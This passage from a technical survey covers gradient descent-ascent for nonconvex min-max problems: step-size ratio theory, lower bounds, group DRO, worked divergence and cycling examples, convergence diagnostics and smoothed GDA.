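The factor in front of δₜ₋₁ must be below 1, or the error could grow. This requires 4κ³ℓ²ηx² < 1/(2κ), so ηx can be at most of order 1/(κ²ℓ). The κ² in the step ratio comes from this requirement.

For κ = 10 and the step sizes above, the factor is 0.951 and the last term is 0.00107‖∇Φ‖²/ℓ². If ‖∇Φ‖ stays roughly constant, δₜ settles at no more than 0.022‖∇Φ‖²/ℓ². Because f is ℓ-smooth, the x-gradient at the current y then differs from ∇Φ by at most 15% of ‖∇Φ‖, so x moves almost as it would under ordinary gradient descent on Φ. After T steps, the average of ‖∇Φ‖² is at most of order Δ/(ηxT), and setting this equal to ε² gives the κ²ε⁻² rate.

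This argument fails when the objective is concave but not strongly concave in y, because the maximiser can jump. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.800 and 0.801. A tiny change in x can reverse their order, which moves the worst-case weights from one corner of the simplex to another. The distance from y to the maximiser then suddenly becomes large, however slowly x moves.

Lin and colleagues therefore track the gap Φ(xₜ) − f(xₜ,yₜ) instead. In the example, weights still at the old corner give a gap of about 0.001, which does little harm. The gap changes slowly when x changes slowly, because both Φ and f change at a rate of at most L.

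The proof then divides the run into blocks of B steps during which x hardly moves. Within a block, the ascent steps maximise an almost fixed concave function, which leaves an average gap of about ℓD²/(2B). The movement of x adds about ηxBL². Longer blocks reduce the first term but increase the second, and the best B makes their sum of order LD√(ℓηx).

For the envelope's gradient to reach ε, the gap must be of order ε²/ℓ, so ηx must be of order ε⁴. The run then takes on the order of 1/(ηxε²) = ε⁻⁶ steps. If ℓ, L and D are 1 and ε = 0.1, a block is 3,200 steps long and x moves by at most 0.00008 within it.

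### The step ratios in numbers

For κ = 10, the strongly concave theorem gives a step ratio of 16 × 11² = 1,936. In the concave case with all constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, ηx is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ and the ratio is about 4.1 × 10⁷. Each descent step then moves x by at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so moving x a distance of 1 takes at least 41 million steps. With noise of variance 1, the ratio doubles to 8.2 × 10⁷, and both step sizes are also thousands of times smaller. (A remark after the theorem prints the order of ηy/ηx as ε⁴. The step sizes in the theorem itself give ε⁻⁴.)

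Some of this comes from loose constants. Tapia-Riera, Castera and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Convergence of Proximal Algorithms for Weakly-convex Min-max Optimization*, give a shorter proof for alternating updates in the strongly concave case that allows any step-size ratio above 2√2κ². They compare this with the 3(κ+1)² that Boţ and Böhm's analysis requires. At κ = 10, the two formulas give 283 and 363 instead of 1,936, but all three grow as κ².

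In their experiments, Lin and colleagues tried much smaller ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000, with ascent steps of 0.1 and 1, and kept the best combination. Their first task was robust logistic regression on six public datasets, where y is a vector of weights on the data points and a quadratic penalty makes f strongly concave in y. On all six datasets, descent-ascent converged faster than a method that nearly solves the inner problem before each descent step.

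They also trained small generative adversarial networks, in which x produces artificial data and y scores how real the data look. In the simplest one, the penalty on y gives μ = 0.002, and ℓ is at least 1 because one parameter of x multiplies one of y. So κ is at least 500, and the theorem would require a ratio of at least 4 million. With a ratio of at most 1,000, descent-ascent still outperformed the adaptive optimisers Adam and RMSprop, but they did better when a small neural network produced the data.

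The theoretical ratios are sufficient for convergence on every problem that meets the assumptions, but these experiments suggest that they are far larger than necessary for many of them. It makes sense to treat the ratio as a hyperparameter and use the theory mainly to decide which way to adjust it, raising it when the inner problem is badly conditioned.

### Losses with kinks

Networks with ReLU activations are not smooth. Lin and colleagues extend their analysis to functions that are L-Lipschitz and weakly convex in x, with the following costs:

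| Objective | Exact gradients | Stochastic gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, strongly concave in y | κ²ε⁻² | κ³ε⁻⁴ |
| Smooth, concave in y | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁸ |
| Nonsmooth, strongly concave in y | ε⁻⁶, up to logarithms | ε⁻⁶, up to logarithms |
| Nonsmooth, concave in y | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻⁸ |

Without smoothness, exact gradients give no better rates than stochastic gradients. In the strongly concave case, the ascent step sizes are 1/μ, 1/(2μ), 1/(3μ) and so on, and this schedule restarts at regular intervals so that y can track changes in x. In the concave case with all constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the step ratio is again 4.1 × 10⁷, but both steps are 1,600 times smaller than in the smooth case.

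Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, point out that the weak convexity assumption can fail for ReLU networks. For example, a ReLU unit with a negative output weight contributes −max(x, 0), which has a downward kink at zero and stays nonconvex whatever multiple of x² is added to it.

Their own method drops the assumption and estimates gradients from function values at random nearby points. It also uses a weaker target, which mixes subgradients from all points within δ of x. In the concave case, the bound for Φ grows as the number of parameters to the power 5.5, a factor of 10³³ for a million parameters. The bound shows that the problem is solvable in principle but does not predict training time.

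### Ha's lower bounds for descent-ascent

An upper bound of κ²ε⁻² leaves open whether better step sizes, or a better proof, could make descent-ascent faster. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, settles this for a somewhat broader class of problems. Instead of strong concavity, Ha assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition,

½‖∇_y f(x,y)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x,y)) for every x and y,

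with no constraint on y. The y-gradient can then vanish only at a global maximum of the inner problem. Strongly concave functions satisfy the condition, but so do some functions that are not concave or have many maximisers.

Ha lets the user choose the step ratio and the step sizes with full knowledge of κ, ℓ, Δ, σ and the length of the run. The ratio must stay fixed during the run, and the step sizes may shrink but not grow. Under these rules, the best possible number of iterations is of order

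κ²ℓΔ/ε² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴.

The same rate holds for simultaneous and alternating updates. A ratio of order κ² with a constant step size attains it.

The noise term contains κ⁴, compared with κ³ in the result of Lin and colleagues. Larger batches cannot remove the difference, because averaging over M examples divides σ² by M but requires M times as many gradient evaluations per step. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues assume strong concavity, while Ha's hard example for noisy gradients satisfies only the PŁ condition.

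When the ratio r is above order κ², the descent steps are r times smaller than the ascent steps, so x can move slowly. One part of Ha's example is a long, gentle slope in x, and x needs on the order of rℓΔ/ε² steps to reach the end. Raising both step sizes helps only up to a point, because ascent steps of 8/ℓ or more make y overshoot its maximum by a growing amount.

The other part of the example turns noise in y into a lasting error in x. A single noisy ascent step disturbs the inner problem without changing Φ. While y adjusts, the x-gradient is wrong and pushes x away from the minimum. y recovers once the ascent step sizes sum to about κ/ℓ, but x returns only once they sum to about r/(ℓκ). This is r/κ² times as long, so errors from many noisy steps accumulate in x. Larger steps cross the slope in fewer iterations but increase this error. The best balance between these effects gives the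 term κ⁴σ²/ε⁴, whatever the ratio.

When the step-size ratio is below order κ², descent-ascent can fail to converge, even with exact gradients. Ha constructs a problem with two variables in x and five in y, whose worst-case loss Φ is a multiple of ‖x‖². Gradient descent on Φ would minimise it easily. In descent-ascent, however, a product of x and y makes the pair rotate, as in a bilinear game. A concave term in y would normally damp the rotation, so Ha adds further y variables that sustain it without violating the PŁ condition. From a suitable starting point, x circles the minimum and ‖∇Φ‖² stays above a fixed fraction of ℓΔ at every step.

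Stretching y relative to x turns this cycle at equal step sizes into one at step-size ratio r. It also reduces the PŁ constant to about ℓ/√r, so κ is about √r. The problem is therefore a counterexample for every ratio up to some constant times κ².

The theorem does not give a usable value for that constant, and it applies only when κ is large enough, so we cannot use it to determine whether a ratio of 100 is safe at κ = 10. The cycle also needs a specially designed objective and starting point, which is compatible with the good results that Lin and colleagues had at small ratios. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee for ratios of smaller order than κ².

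The cycling example is not strongly concave, so it also leaves open what ratio of step sizes strongly concave problems need. Ha cites an earlier local analysis, as do Lin and colleagues, in which a ratio of order κ is necessary and sufficient for convergence near a solution. A ratio of order κ² is enough from any starting point, but it is not known whether a ratio between the two would also be enough. There is a similar gap in the bounds on the number of steps. Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, prove that descent-ascent needs at least order κε⁻² steps at any step sizes, which is a factor of κ below the upper bound.

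Under the PŁ condition, smoothed GDA, which keeps x near a slowly moving anchor, has a guarantee of κε⁻² + κ²σ²ε⁻⁴ up to logarithmic factors. Descent-ascent is therefore slower in the worst case by a factor of κ with exact gradients and κ² when noise dominates. Ha's proof does not cover step sizes that rise during the run or become negative, so such schedules might do better.

### Lower bounds for all gradient methods

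Other lower bounds apply to classes of methods that use only the values and gradients of f. They show how much of the complexity is due to the problem and how much to descent-ascent. The table gives the dependence on κ and ε, and for stochastic gradients it gives only the term that dominates at small ε.

| Problem in y | Descent-ascent | Best known method | Lower bound for all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
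| Strongly concave, exact gradients | κ²ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² |
| Strongly concave, stochastic | κ³ε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ |
| PŁ condition, exact gradients | κ²ε⁻² | κε⁻² | κε⁻² |
| PŁ condition, stochastic | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ | κ²ε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ |
| Concave, exact gradients | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ |
| Concave, stochastic | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |

*Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) raised the stochastic lower bound for strong concavity from κ^(1/3)ε⁻⁴ to κε⁻⁴. The same bound holds under the weaker PŁ condition. For exact gradients under the PŁ condition, *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization* (Pan and Li, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the κε⁻² lower bound. Smoothed GDA is therefore optimal in that setting, up to logarithmic factors.

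In January 2025, Lin and colleagues described the lower bound for the concave but not strongly concave case as open. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) have since proved lower bounds of order ε⁻³ for exact gradients and ε⁻⁶ for stochastic gradients in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. Both match the complexity of the best known methods, up to a logarithmic factor in the exact case.

Their proof uses a chain of variables that all start at zero. A method can reach the next variable in x only after information has passed through a block of variables in y, one gradient at a time. There are about ℓΔ/ε² variables in x, and each block is about ℓD/ε long, so passing through the whole chain takes about ℓ²DΔ/ε³ gradients. For noisy gradients, Wu and colleagues make each link in a block appear only with a small probability.

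The proof assumes that a method leaves a variable at zero until some gradient has a nonzero entry for it. In *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) removed this restriction for deterministic methods and designed an algorithm that reaches ε⁻³ without the logarithm. They found that the optimal rate for stationarity of f is ε⁻²·⁵, so finding a stationary point of the worst-case loss is harder than finding one of f for every deterministic method, not only descent-ascent.

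Variance reduction, which reuses earlier gradients to cancel noise, does not improve on the stochastic bound. In ordinary nonconvex minimisation, it can reduce the number of gradient evaluations from order ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ if the sampled gradients change smoothly on average. Song and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, show that ε⁻⁶ remains a lower bound in the concave min-max case under such an assumption.

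In the concave case, the complexity bound for descent-ascent is of order ε⁻⁶, while other methods reach ε⁻³, which is a thousand times smaller at ε = 0.1. Li and colleagues prove a matching ε⁻⁶ lower bound for two-timescale descent-ascent, so a sharper analysis would not close the gap. Most methods that reach ε⁻³ solve a series of subproblems with inner loops, although Pan and colleagues cite a single-loop method from 2026 with the same leading rate. Smoothed GDA, which also has a single loop, reaches ε⁻⁴.

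### Which rates apply to group DRO

The group DRO objective is linear in the weights q, so μ = 0, κ is infinite, and the strongly concave theorem does not apply. Ha's results do not apply either, because they assume y is unconstrained, and a non-constant linear function has no maximum without constraints. If the group losses are smooth, the concave rates apply, which are ε⁻⁶ with exact gradients and ε⁻⁸ with stochastic gradients. For the simplex, D² = 2, so the theoretical step ratio is about 82 million when ℓ = L = 1 and ε = 0.1.

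Even these guarantees do not quite fit common practice. Lin and colleagues analyse ascent with Euclidean projection, whereas Sagawa and colleagues use exponentiated gradient.

A quadratic penalty on q restores strong concavity but does not speed up convergence to a stationary point of the original Φ. The penalty changes Φ by an amount proportional to μ. For the envelope's gradient to be accurate to within ε, that change must be of order ε², so μ must be too. Then κ is of order ε⁻², and the strongly concave rate κ²ε⁻² becomes ε⁻⁶ again. For stationarity of f, the penalty can change the q-gradient by up to ε, so a μ of order ε is small enough and the rate improves to ε⁻⁴. Li and colleagues prove that descent-ascent with a penalty can do no better than these two rates.

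The penalty does help if the modeller accepts the penalised worst-case loss as the objective and keeps μ fixed. In the earlier example with four groups and μ = 0.027, κ is about 37 if ℓ = 1. Lin and colleagues' theorem then gives a step ratio of about 23,000, and Tapia-Riera and colleagues' theorem gives about 3,900 for alternating updates. With μ fixed and exact gradients, the computation needed for a more accurate stationary point grows only as ε⁻².

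## Divergence, cycling and how to check a result

Gradient descent-ascent can fail on a function of two variables, even with exact gradients. Such small examples are useful because we can calculate every step and then look for the same patterns when training larger models.

### Rotation around a saddle point

Let f(x,y) = xy, with x and y unconstrained. The only saddle point is (0,0). The x-gradient is y and the y-gradient is x, so a simultaneous update with step size η moves the pair (x,y) by η times (−y, x). This move is at right angles to the line from the saddle point to (x,y), so by Pythagoras's theorem each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + η²).

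With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of 1.64 after 100 steps and 145 after 1,000. Smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, covering the same arc takes 1,000 steps instead of 100, and the distance grows by 5% over those 1,000 steps. Unequal step sizes also diverge, because the long-run growth factor per step is √(1 + ηxηy), which is above 1 for any positive step sizes.

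Alternating updates leave the quantity x² + y² − ηxy unchanged, so for η below 2 the iterates stay on an ellipse around the solution. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved that the iterates neither diverge nor converge. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends this result to bilinear functions of many variables, and proves that the iterates stay some minimum distance from the solution if the step sizes are small enough. Mini-batch noise makes the iterates drift outwards, because the updates don't pull them back towards the solution. If each gradient has noise of variance σ², every iteration adds 2η²σ² to the expected value of x² + y² − ηxy. With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the iterates are typically about 10 from the solution after 5,000 steps.

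Averaging the iterates gives convergence with alternating updates but not with simultaneous ones. Each descent step subtracts ηy from x, so the average of the first T values of y is (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT). With alternating updates x stays bounded, so this average shrinks like 1/T. The same formula holds for simultaneous updates, but x_T grows exponentially. Starting at distance 1 with η = 0.1, the average is 0.26 from the solution after 100 steps, 0.12 after 200 and 1.44 after 1,000. Stopping at 200 steps would therefore give the false impression that the average converges.

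In robust learning the uncertainty set is usually bounded. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is Φ(x) = |x|. Projection then stops the spiral from growing, but the iterates still do not settle. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, x swings between about −1.1 and 1.1. If we reduce the descent step to 0.001, giving a step ratio of 100, x swings between about −0.1 and 0.1, while y still moves between −1 and 1. For small steps, the swing in x is proportional to one over the square root of the step ratio. The cycling is therefore compatible with the theorems of Lin and colleagues, which cover this bounded problem but guarantee only a nearly stationary x.

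### A step ratio that is too small

The next function is strongly concave in y, but descent-ascent can still diverge on it:

f(x,y) = −x²/2 + xy − 0.05y².

The best response to x is y = 10x, which gives Φ(x) = 4.5x². Gradient descent on Φ would quickly reach x = 0. In descent-ascent, the x-gradient is −x + y. When x is positive and y is still below x, this gradient is negative, so the descent step moves x away from the minimum.

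The y-gradient is x − 0.1y, so one simultaneous update multiplies the pair (x,y) by the matrix

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **new x** | 1 + ηx | −ηx |
| **new y** | ηy | 1 − 0.1ηy |

The long-run growth factor is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. When the two eigenvalues are complex, they are a conjugate pair, and the size of each is the square root of the determinant,

(1 + ηx)(1 − 0.1ηy) + ηxηy.

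With both step sizes equal to 0.5, the determinant is 1.5 × 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.675, and the distance grows by a factor of about 1.29 per step. Starting from (1, 0), four updates take the pair to about (2.5, 3.2), and Φ rises from 4.5 to 28. With ηy = 0.5 and ηx = 0.025, a ratio of 20, the determinant is 0.98625 and the factor is 0.993, so the distance halves about every 100 steps.

The table keeps the ascent step at 0.5 and varies only the descent step.

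| Step ratio | Descent step | Long-run factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.294 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.011 |
| 14.5 | 0.034 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.978 |
| 380 | 0.0013 | 0.976 |
| 1,936 | 0.00026 | 0.998 |

For κ = 10, the theorem of Lin and colleagues gives the last ratio. That ratio is safe but slow, because x hardly moves.

The determinant is below 1 only if the ratio exceeds 10 + 9ηy. With an ascent step of 0.5, the ratio must exceed 14.5. Smaller ascent steps lower this threshold towards 10, but at a ratio of 10 or less, descent-ascent diverges however small the steps are.

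When ℓ is measured separately for x, for y and for their interaction, this function has ℓ = 1 and μ = 0.1, so the threshold of 10 is κ. In *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022) use this family of functions to prove that a ratio of κ or less does not guarantee convergence, whatever the step size. They also prove that a ratio of 2κ, with an ascent step of 1/(4ℓ), is enough for any smooth function if the algorithm starts close to a solution where f curves strictly downwards in y and Φ curves strictly upwards, and that the 2 can be replaced by any constant above 1. A ratio of order κ is therefore necessary and sufficient for local convergence.

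Their proof works because any such function is nearly quadratic close to the solution, so an update is again multiplication by a fixed matrix. For complex eigenvalues, the damping per unit of descent step is at least μ(r − κ)/2 at ratio r, and the example above attains this bound. The result holds from any starting point for quadratic functions, but for other functions it does not guarantee that the algorithm gets close to a solution. Ha showed that ratios of smaller order than κ² can fail globally under the PŁ condition.

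Gradient descent-ascent converges at lower ratios on some functions. Li and colleagues generated random quadratic functions with κ = 100 and showed the results for two of them. A ratio far below 2κ gave the fastest convergence on the first but led to divergence on the second, so a small ratio that worked on one problem may fail on a similar one.

### A cycle when each problem is easy on its own

If f satisfies the PŁ condition in both variables, gradient steps on one variable find its best value when the other is held fixed. Updating both together can still fail to find the saddle point. Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructed a smooth function on a square that satisfies the PŁ condition in x and in y and has one saddle point, at the centre. From a whole region of starting points, the descent-ascent path circles the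 saddle point for ever.

The result concerns the limit of infinitely small steps, with x and y moving at equal speed. Near the centre, the function is approximately 0.127x² + xy − 0.127y², and paths that start there spiral inwards. Further out, Mourrat first chose the level curves of f and then assigned a value to each. On each horizontal line, the x-gradient is zero at no more than one point, where f curves upwards in x. The same holds for the y-gradient on each vertical line, except that f curves downwards in y. On a bounded square, this ensures the PŁ condition in both variables. The level curves of f also keep a fourth-degree polynomial in x and y constant along the path. The polynomial's level curves are closed loops shaped like tilted, rounded squares, so a path that starts on one of these loops stays on it.

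Strong convexity in x does not remove the cycle. Mourrat replaced f with e^(βf)/β, which multiplies both gradients by the same positive number at each point, so the path follows the same loop at a different speed. For large enough β, the new function is strongly convex in x and still satisfies the PŁ condition in y.

Mourrat expects discrete steps to fail too but leaves the proof to future work. Part of the argument is simple for simultaneous updates, because the preserved polynomial is convex and a straight step along the tangent of a loop cannot lower it. The iterates therefore drift outwards in the outer region, as they do for xy. Earlier convergence proofs under the two-sided PŁ condition avoid this drift by making y move much faster than x.

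In Mourrat's example, the outcome depends on the starting point, so one successful run does not show that an algorithm is reliable on a given objective. Testing the descent and ascent steps separately would not reveal the problem either, because each works well alone.

### When the inner problem is not concave

If f is nonconvex in x and nonconcave in y, other methods face the difficulty too. Three hardness results concern the modest goal of finding a pair (x,y) at which no small permitted change in x alone or y alone improves that variable's objective by more than ε to first order. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds the equivalent point in about 1/ε² steps in any dimension because every step lowers the objective, whereas descent-ascent has no quantity that it always lowers.

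*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding this pair is PPAD-hard when every variable lies between 0 and 1, even if the algorithm has a complete description of f. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, including finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest members. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms that can only evaluate f and its gradient at chosen points. The number of evaluations they need grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for moderate accuracy and with unlimited computation between evaluations. This bound does not depend on any unproven assumption.

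These constructions use many variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that the problem is already hard when x and y are single numbers. Any deterministic algorithm that only evaluates f and its gradient needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so two more digits of accuracy cost about ten times as much. With a complete description of f, the problem is CLS-hard. This makes an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits very unlikely. (CLS is the part of PPAD that also contains the problem of finding stationary points in ordinary minimisation.)

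These results rule out an efficient method with a guarantee for every smooth nonconcave objective. We should therefore not expect a better proof or step-size rule to give adversarial training of deep networks such a guarantee without further assumptions. But the hard functions encode logic circuits or long paths in graphs, and the theorems do not show that a particular network's loss resembles them. The two-dimensional result also concerns only high-accuracy solutions, since a grid search over two variables can find a rough one.

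The results do not apply to group DRO, whose objective is linear in the weights. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of gradient evaluations is enough for nonconvex-concave problems, provided the permitted values of x and y are independent. If the constraints link x and y, for example by letting the adversary's budget depend on the model parameters, an earlier hardness result applies even when f is concave in y.

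Some nonconcave problems have enough structure to be tractable. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a method that needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, under a regularity condition. The condition holds, for example, if the relevant region is bounded and f has no direction of zero curvature in y wherever the y-gradient is zero. The method finds a stationary pair, but y may be a local minimum of the inner problem instead of a maximum.

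In one of their examples, an adversary can shift a regression label by u, where u is between −5 and 5. At x = 0 the loss is u²/2. The gradient at u = 0 is zero, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves and gives a loss of 0. The worst-case loss is 12.5, at u = ±5.

### Why a flat loss curve proves little

The usual training curve plots f(x,y), and in ordinary minimisation a flat curve suggests that training has converged. In descent-ascent, each iteration changes f by approximately

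−ηx‖∇ₓf‖² + ηy‖∇_y f‖²

when there are no constraints and the steps are small. The curve is flat when these two terms cancel, which can happen while both gradients are large.

Smoothing the objective makes it even more misleading as a check on convergence. Suppose f = xy, with y between −1 and 1, and we run alternating gradient descent-ascent with step size 0.1 from (0.9, 0). The objective swings between −0.39 and 0.43, but its average over a full cycle is only 0.02. A plot of averages over long intervals would show a nearly flat line close to the optimal value, 0, even though the worst-case objective Φ(x) = |x| swings between 0 and 0.9 and averages 0.57.

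The value of f can rise during a successful run. When Li and colleagues used a ratio of 2κ² on a random quadratic function, f rose for about 1,000 steps while y caught up with an almost stationary x, then fell as x minimised the worst-case loss. Someone who watched only f might have stopped the run just as it began to work. A fall in f can also mislead, since f falls if x moves to a point that the current y does not penalise.

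### Solving the inner problem with x fixed

A better check is to save the model parameters, hold them fixed and solve the inner problem accurately to find the worst-case loss Φ(x). Where a dual exists, it gives Φ(x) exactly. In group DRO, Φ(x) is the largest group loss, measured on a large sample. Plotting Φ(x) for a series of saved models shows whether it is falling.

The gap Φ(x) − f(x,y) then measures how far the ascent has fallen behind. In the quadratic example with equal steps, f is a moderate 4.5 after four updates, but Φ is 28.1. The gap of 23.6 shows that the descent step is using the wrong y. In a stochastic run, both terms should be computed on the same data, because a mini-batch estimate of f adds noise to the gap.

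If f is concave in y, we can bound the gap without solving the inner problem:

Φ(x) − f(x,y) ≤ max over y′ in Y of ⟨∇_y f(x,y), y′ − y⟩.

The right-hand side is a linear maximisation, which is easy to solve for common sets. For group weights, it equals the gap, which is the largest group loss minus the weighted loss. If f is μ-strongly concave in y and y is unconstrained, the gap is also at most ‖∇_y f‖²/(2μ). For example, if μ = 0.1 and the y-gradient has length 0.1, the gap is at most 0.05.

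A small gap only shows that y is close to the worst case for the current x. At x = 0.9 in the bounded problem, y = 1 gives a gap of zero, but Φ is 0.9 and its minimum is 0. The gap is therefore a check on the ascent, and we also need the curve of Φ to judge the descent.

Input perturbations of a deep network generally have no exact dual, so the practical substitute is to run the ascent for longer than in training, from several random starting points, and keep the highest loss. Random starts avoid failures like the one at u = 0 in the regression example. The highest loss found is only a lower bound on Φ(x), so it can show that a model is less robust than it appeared in training, but cannot prove that the model is robust.

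### What to look for in the weights

Plotting the group weights over time can reveal a cycle that the loss curve averages out. In the earlier example of two groups with losses 0.5 + 0.1x and 0.5 − 0.1x, a positive x raises the first group's weight, which pushes x down until the second group becomes the worse one and the weights swing back. With exponentiated gradient, a descent step of 0.1 and an ascent step of 0.01, a full cycle takes about 2,000 steps when the swings are small. If the training code recorded the weights once every 2,000 steps, the plot would be almost flat. Recording them much more often avoids this and adds little overhead for a few groups.

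Oscillating weights matter most when Φ oscillates too. If Φ stays low and steady while the weights oscillate, x may already be good enough, as in the bounded problem at a high step ratio.

Collapse onto one group is harder to interpret, because a weight near 1 is correct when that group is clearly the worst but wrong if another group now has a higher loss. The second case can happen because exponentiated gradient accumulates old losses. Comparing the most heavily weighted group with the group that has the highest loss on a large sample distinguishes the two cases. If they are the same group but its loss does not fall, its examples may be mislabelled or too hard for the model, and changing the step sizes is unlikely to help.

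### Changing the step sizes

If the gap is large or Φ oscillates, the next test is to divide the descent step by 10 and keep the ascent step fixed. In the quadratic example, raising the ratio of ascent step to descent step from 1 to 10 and then to 100 changes the factor per step from 1.294 to 1.011 and then to 0.978. Such an improvement suggests that the ascent was too slow. For a fair comparison, runs with smaller descent steps need more iterations, because x moves less in each one.

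A second test is to lower both step sizes by the same factor, which keeps their ratio fixed. At a ratio of 12, the quadratic example diverges with an ascent step of 0.5 but converges with 0.1, so the divergence was caused by the size of the steps. At a ratio of 10 or less, smaller steps only slow the divergence. If the swings stay the same size and take proportionally more iterations, the cycle comes from the objective and the ratio, as in Mourrat's example, and smaller steps alone will not remove it.

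Raising the ratio of the ascent step to the descent step can make results worse. Li and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks on two image datasets with ratios of 1, 10 and 100. Equal steps worked well, while lowering the descent step slowed training and left a larger final distance between the generated and real data, which they used as an estimate of Φ. The theory does not cover these networks, so the best ratio has to be found by comparing Φ across runs.

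### Why the last iterate needs its own check

Lin and colleagues prove that the run reaches a nearly stationary x at some point within a certain number of steps. The bounded version of xy shows how weak this guarantee can be. With equal step sizes of 0.1, x passes within 0.05 of the minimum twice in every turn, but if the run stops a quarter of a turn later, x is about 1.1 away.

In theory, the gradient at the last iterate can be much larger than average. Suppose the average of ‖∇Φ‖² over 10,000 steps is 0.0001, which gives a root-mean-square gradient length of 0.01. The squared gradient lengths then add up to 1, so the last gradient could have length 1 if all the others were zero. A randomly chosen iterate is safer. At most a quarter of the iterates can have a gradient longer than 0.02, so if we draw five at random, the chance that all five exceed 0.02 is below 1 in 1,000.

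Extragradient and optimistic methods are designed to stop the iterates from rotating, and with exact gradients their last iterates converge on bilinear problems. Zheng, Li and So (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that with noisy gradients these methods may fail to converge even on bilinear problems.

According to Lin and colleagues, practitioners usually return an iterate at which the learning curve has stopped changing much. This is reasonable only if the curve plots Φ. If it plots something else, it is safer to compare Φ across several saved models.

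## Variants that repair or speed up the method

If new step sizes don't stop a cycle or bring y close enough to the worst case, one can change the update rule. Most variants of gradient descent-ascent target one fault, such as oscillation, a lagging y, rotation or gradient noise, and each adds some computation or a few hyperparameters.

### Anchoring x to damp oscillation

Smoothed GDA adds a third variable z, an anchor that slowly follows x, and a penalty that pulls x towards it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, take descent and ascent steps on f(x,y) + (p/2)‖x − z‖² and then move the anchor:

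```
x = x − ηx·(gradient of f in x + p·(x − z))
y = P(y + ηy·gradient of f in y), using the new x
z = z + β·(x − z)
```

With β = 1 the anchor always equals x, which gives plain GDA. Each iteration requires no extra gradients, only memory for a second copy of the parameters.

The anchor z damps oscillation on f(x,y) = xy. Let p = 1 and let both step sizes be 0.1. For a fixed z, the penalised function has its saddle point at x = 0, y = z, and the pull towards z makes the distance to it shrink by about 5% per iteration. The anchor then moves towards x, which is near 0, and y follows the anchor. With β = 0.01, all three variables shrink by about 1% per iteration.

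For nonconvex f, a penalty with p > ℓ also makes the function strongly convex in x. If x and y have converged for the current anchor, the anchor's update is a gradient step of size β/p on a Moreau envelope of Φ. The anchor therefore has to move slowly, but x does not. For ℓ = 1 and p = 4, the convergence theorem allows a descent step of 0.19, an ascent step of 0.03 and a β of 0.0002. The descent step is larger than the ascent step, whereas the theory for plain GDA requires it to be much smaller.

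The number of iterations is of order 1/(βε²), so the rate depends on how large β can be. An imperfect y shifts the x that the anchor moves towards. If the inner problem is a maximum over finitely many losses, as in group DRO, then near a solution this shift is at most proportional to the length of an ascent step. β can then stay fixed as ε shrinks, and the method needs on the order of ε⁻² iterations to make f stationary. In general, only the square of the shift has such a bound, so β must be of order ε² and the method needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations.

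The faster rate requires exact gradients, bounded iterates and strict complementarity. Strict complementarity means that, at a solution, every group with zero weight has a strictly lower loss than the worst groups. The largest safe β depends on constants that a user usually cannot compute.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the general ε⁻⁴ rate also holds for stationarity of the worst-case loss Φ and is tight for this algorithm. Their variant with a small quadratic penalty on y improves the rate for stationarity of f to ε⁻³ but leaves the rate for Φ at ε⁻⁴, so it offers little benefit for robust learning.

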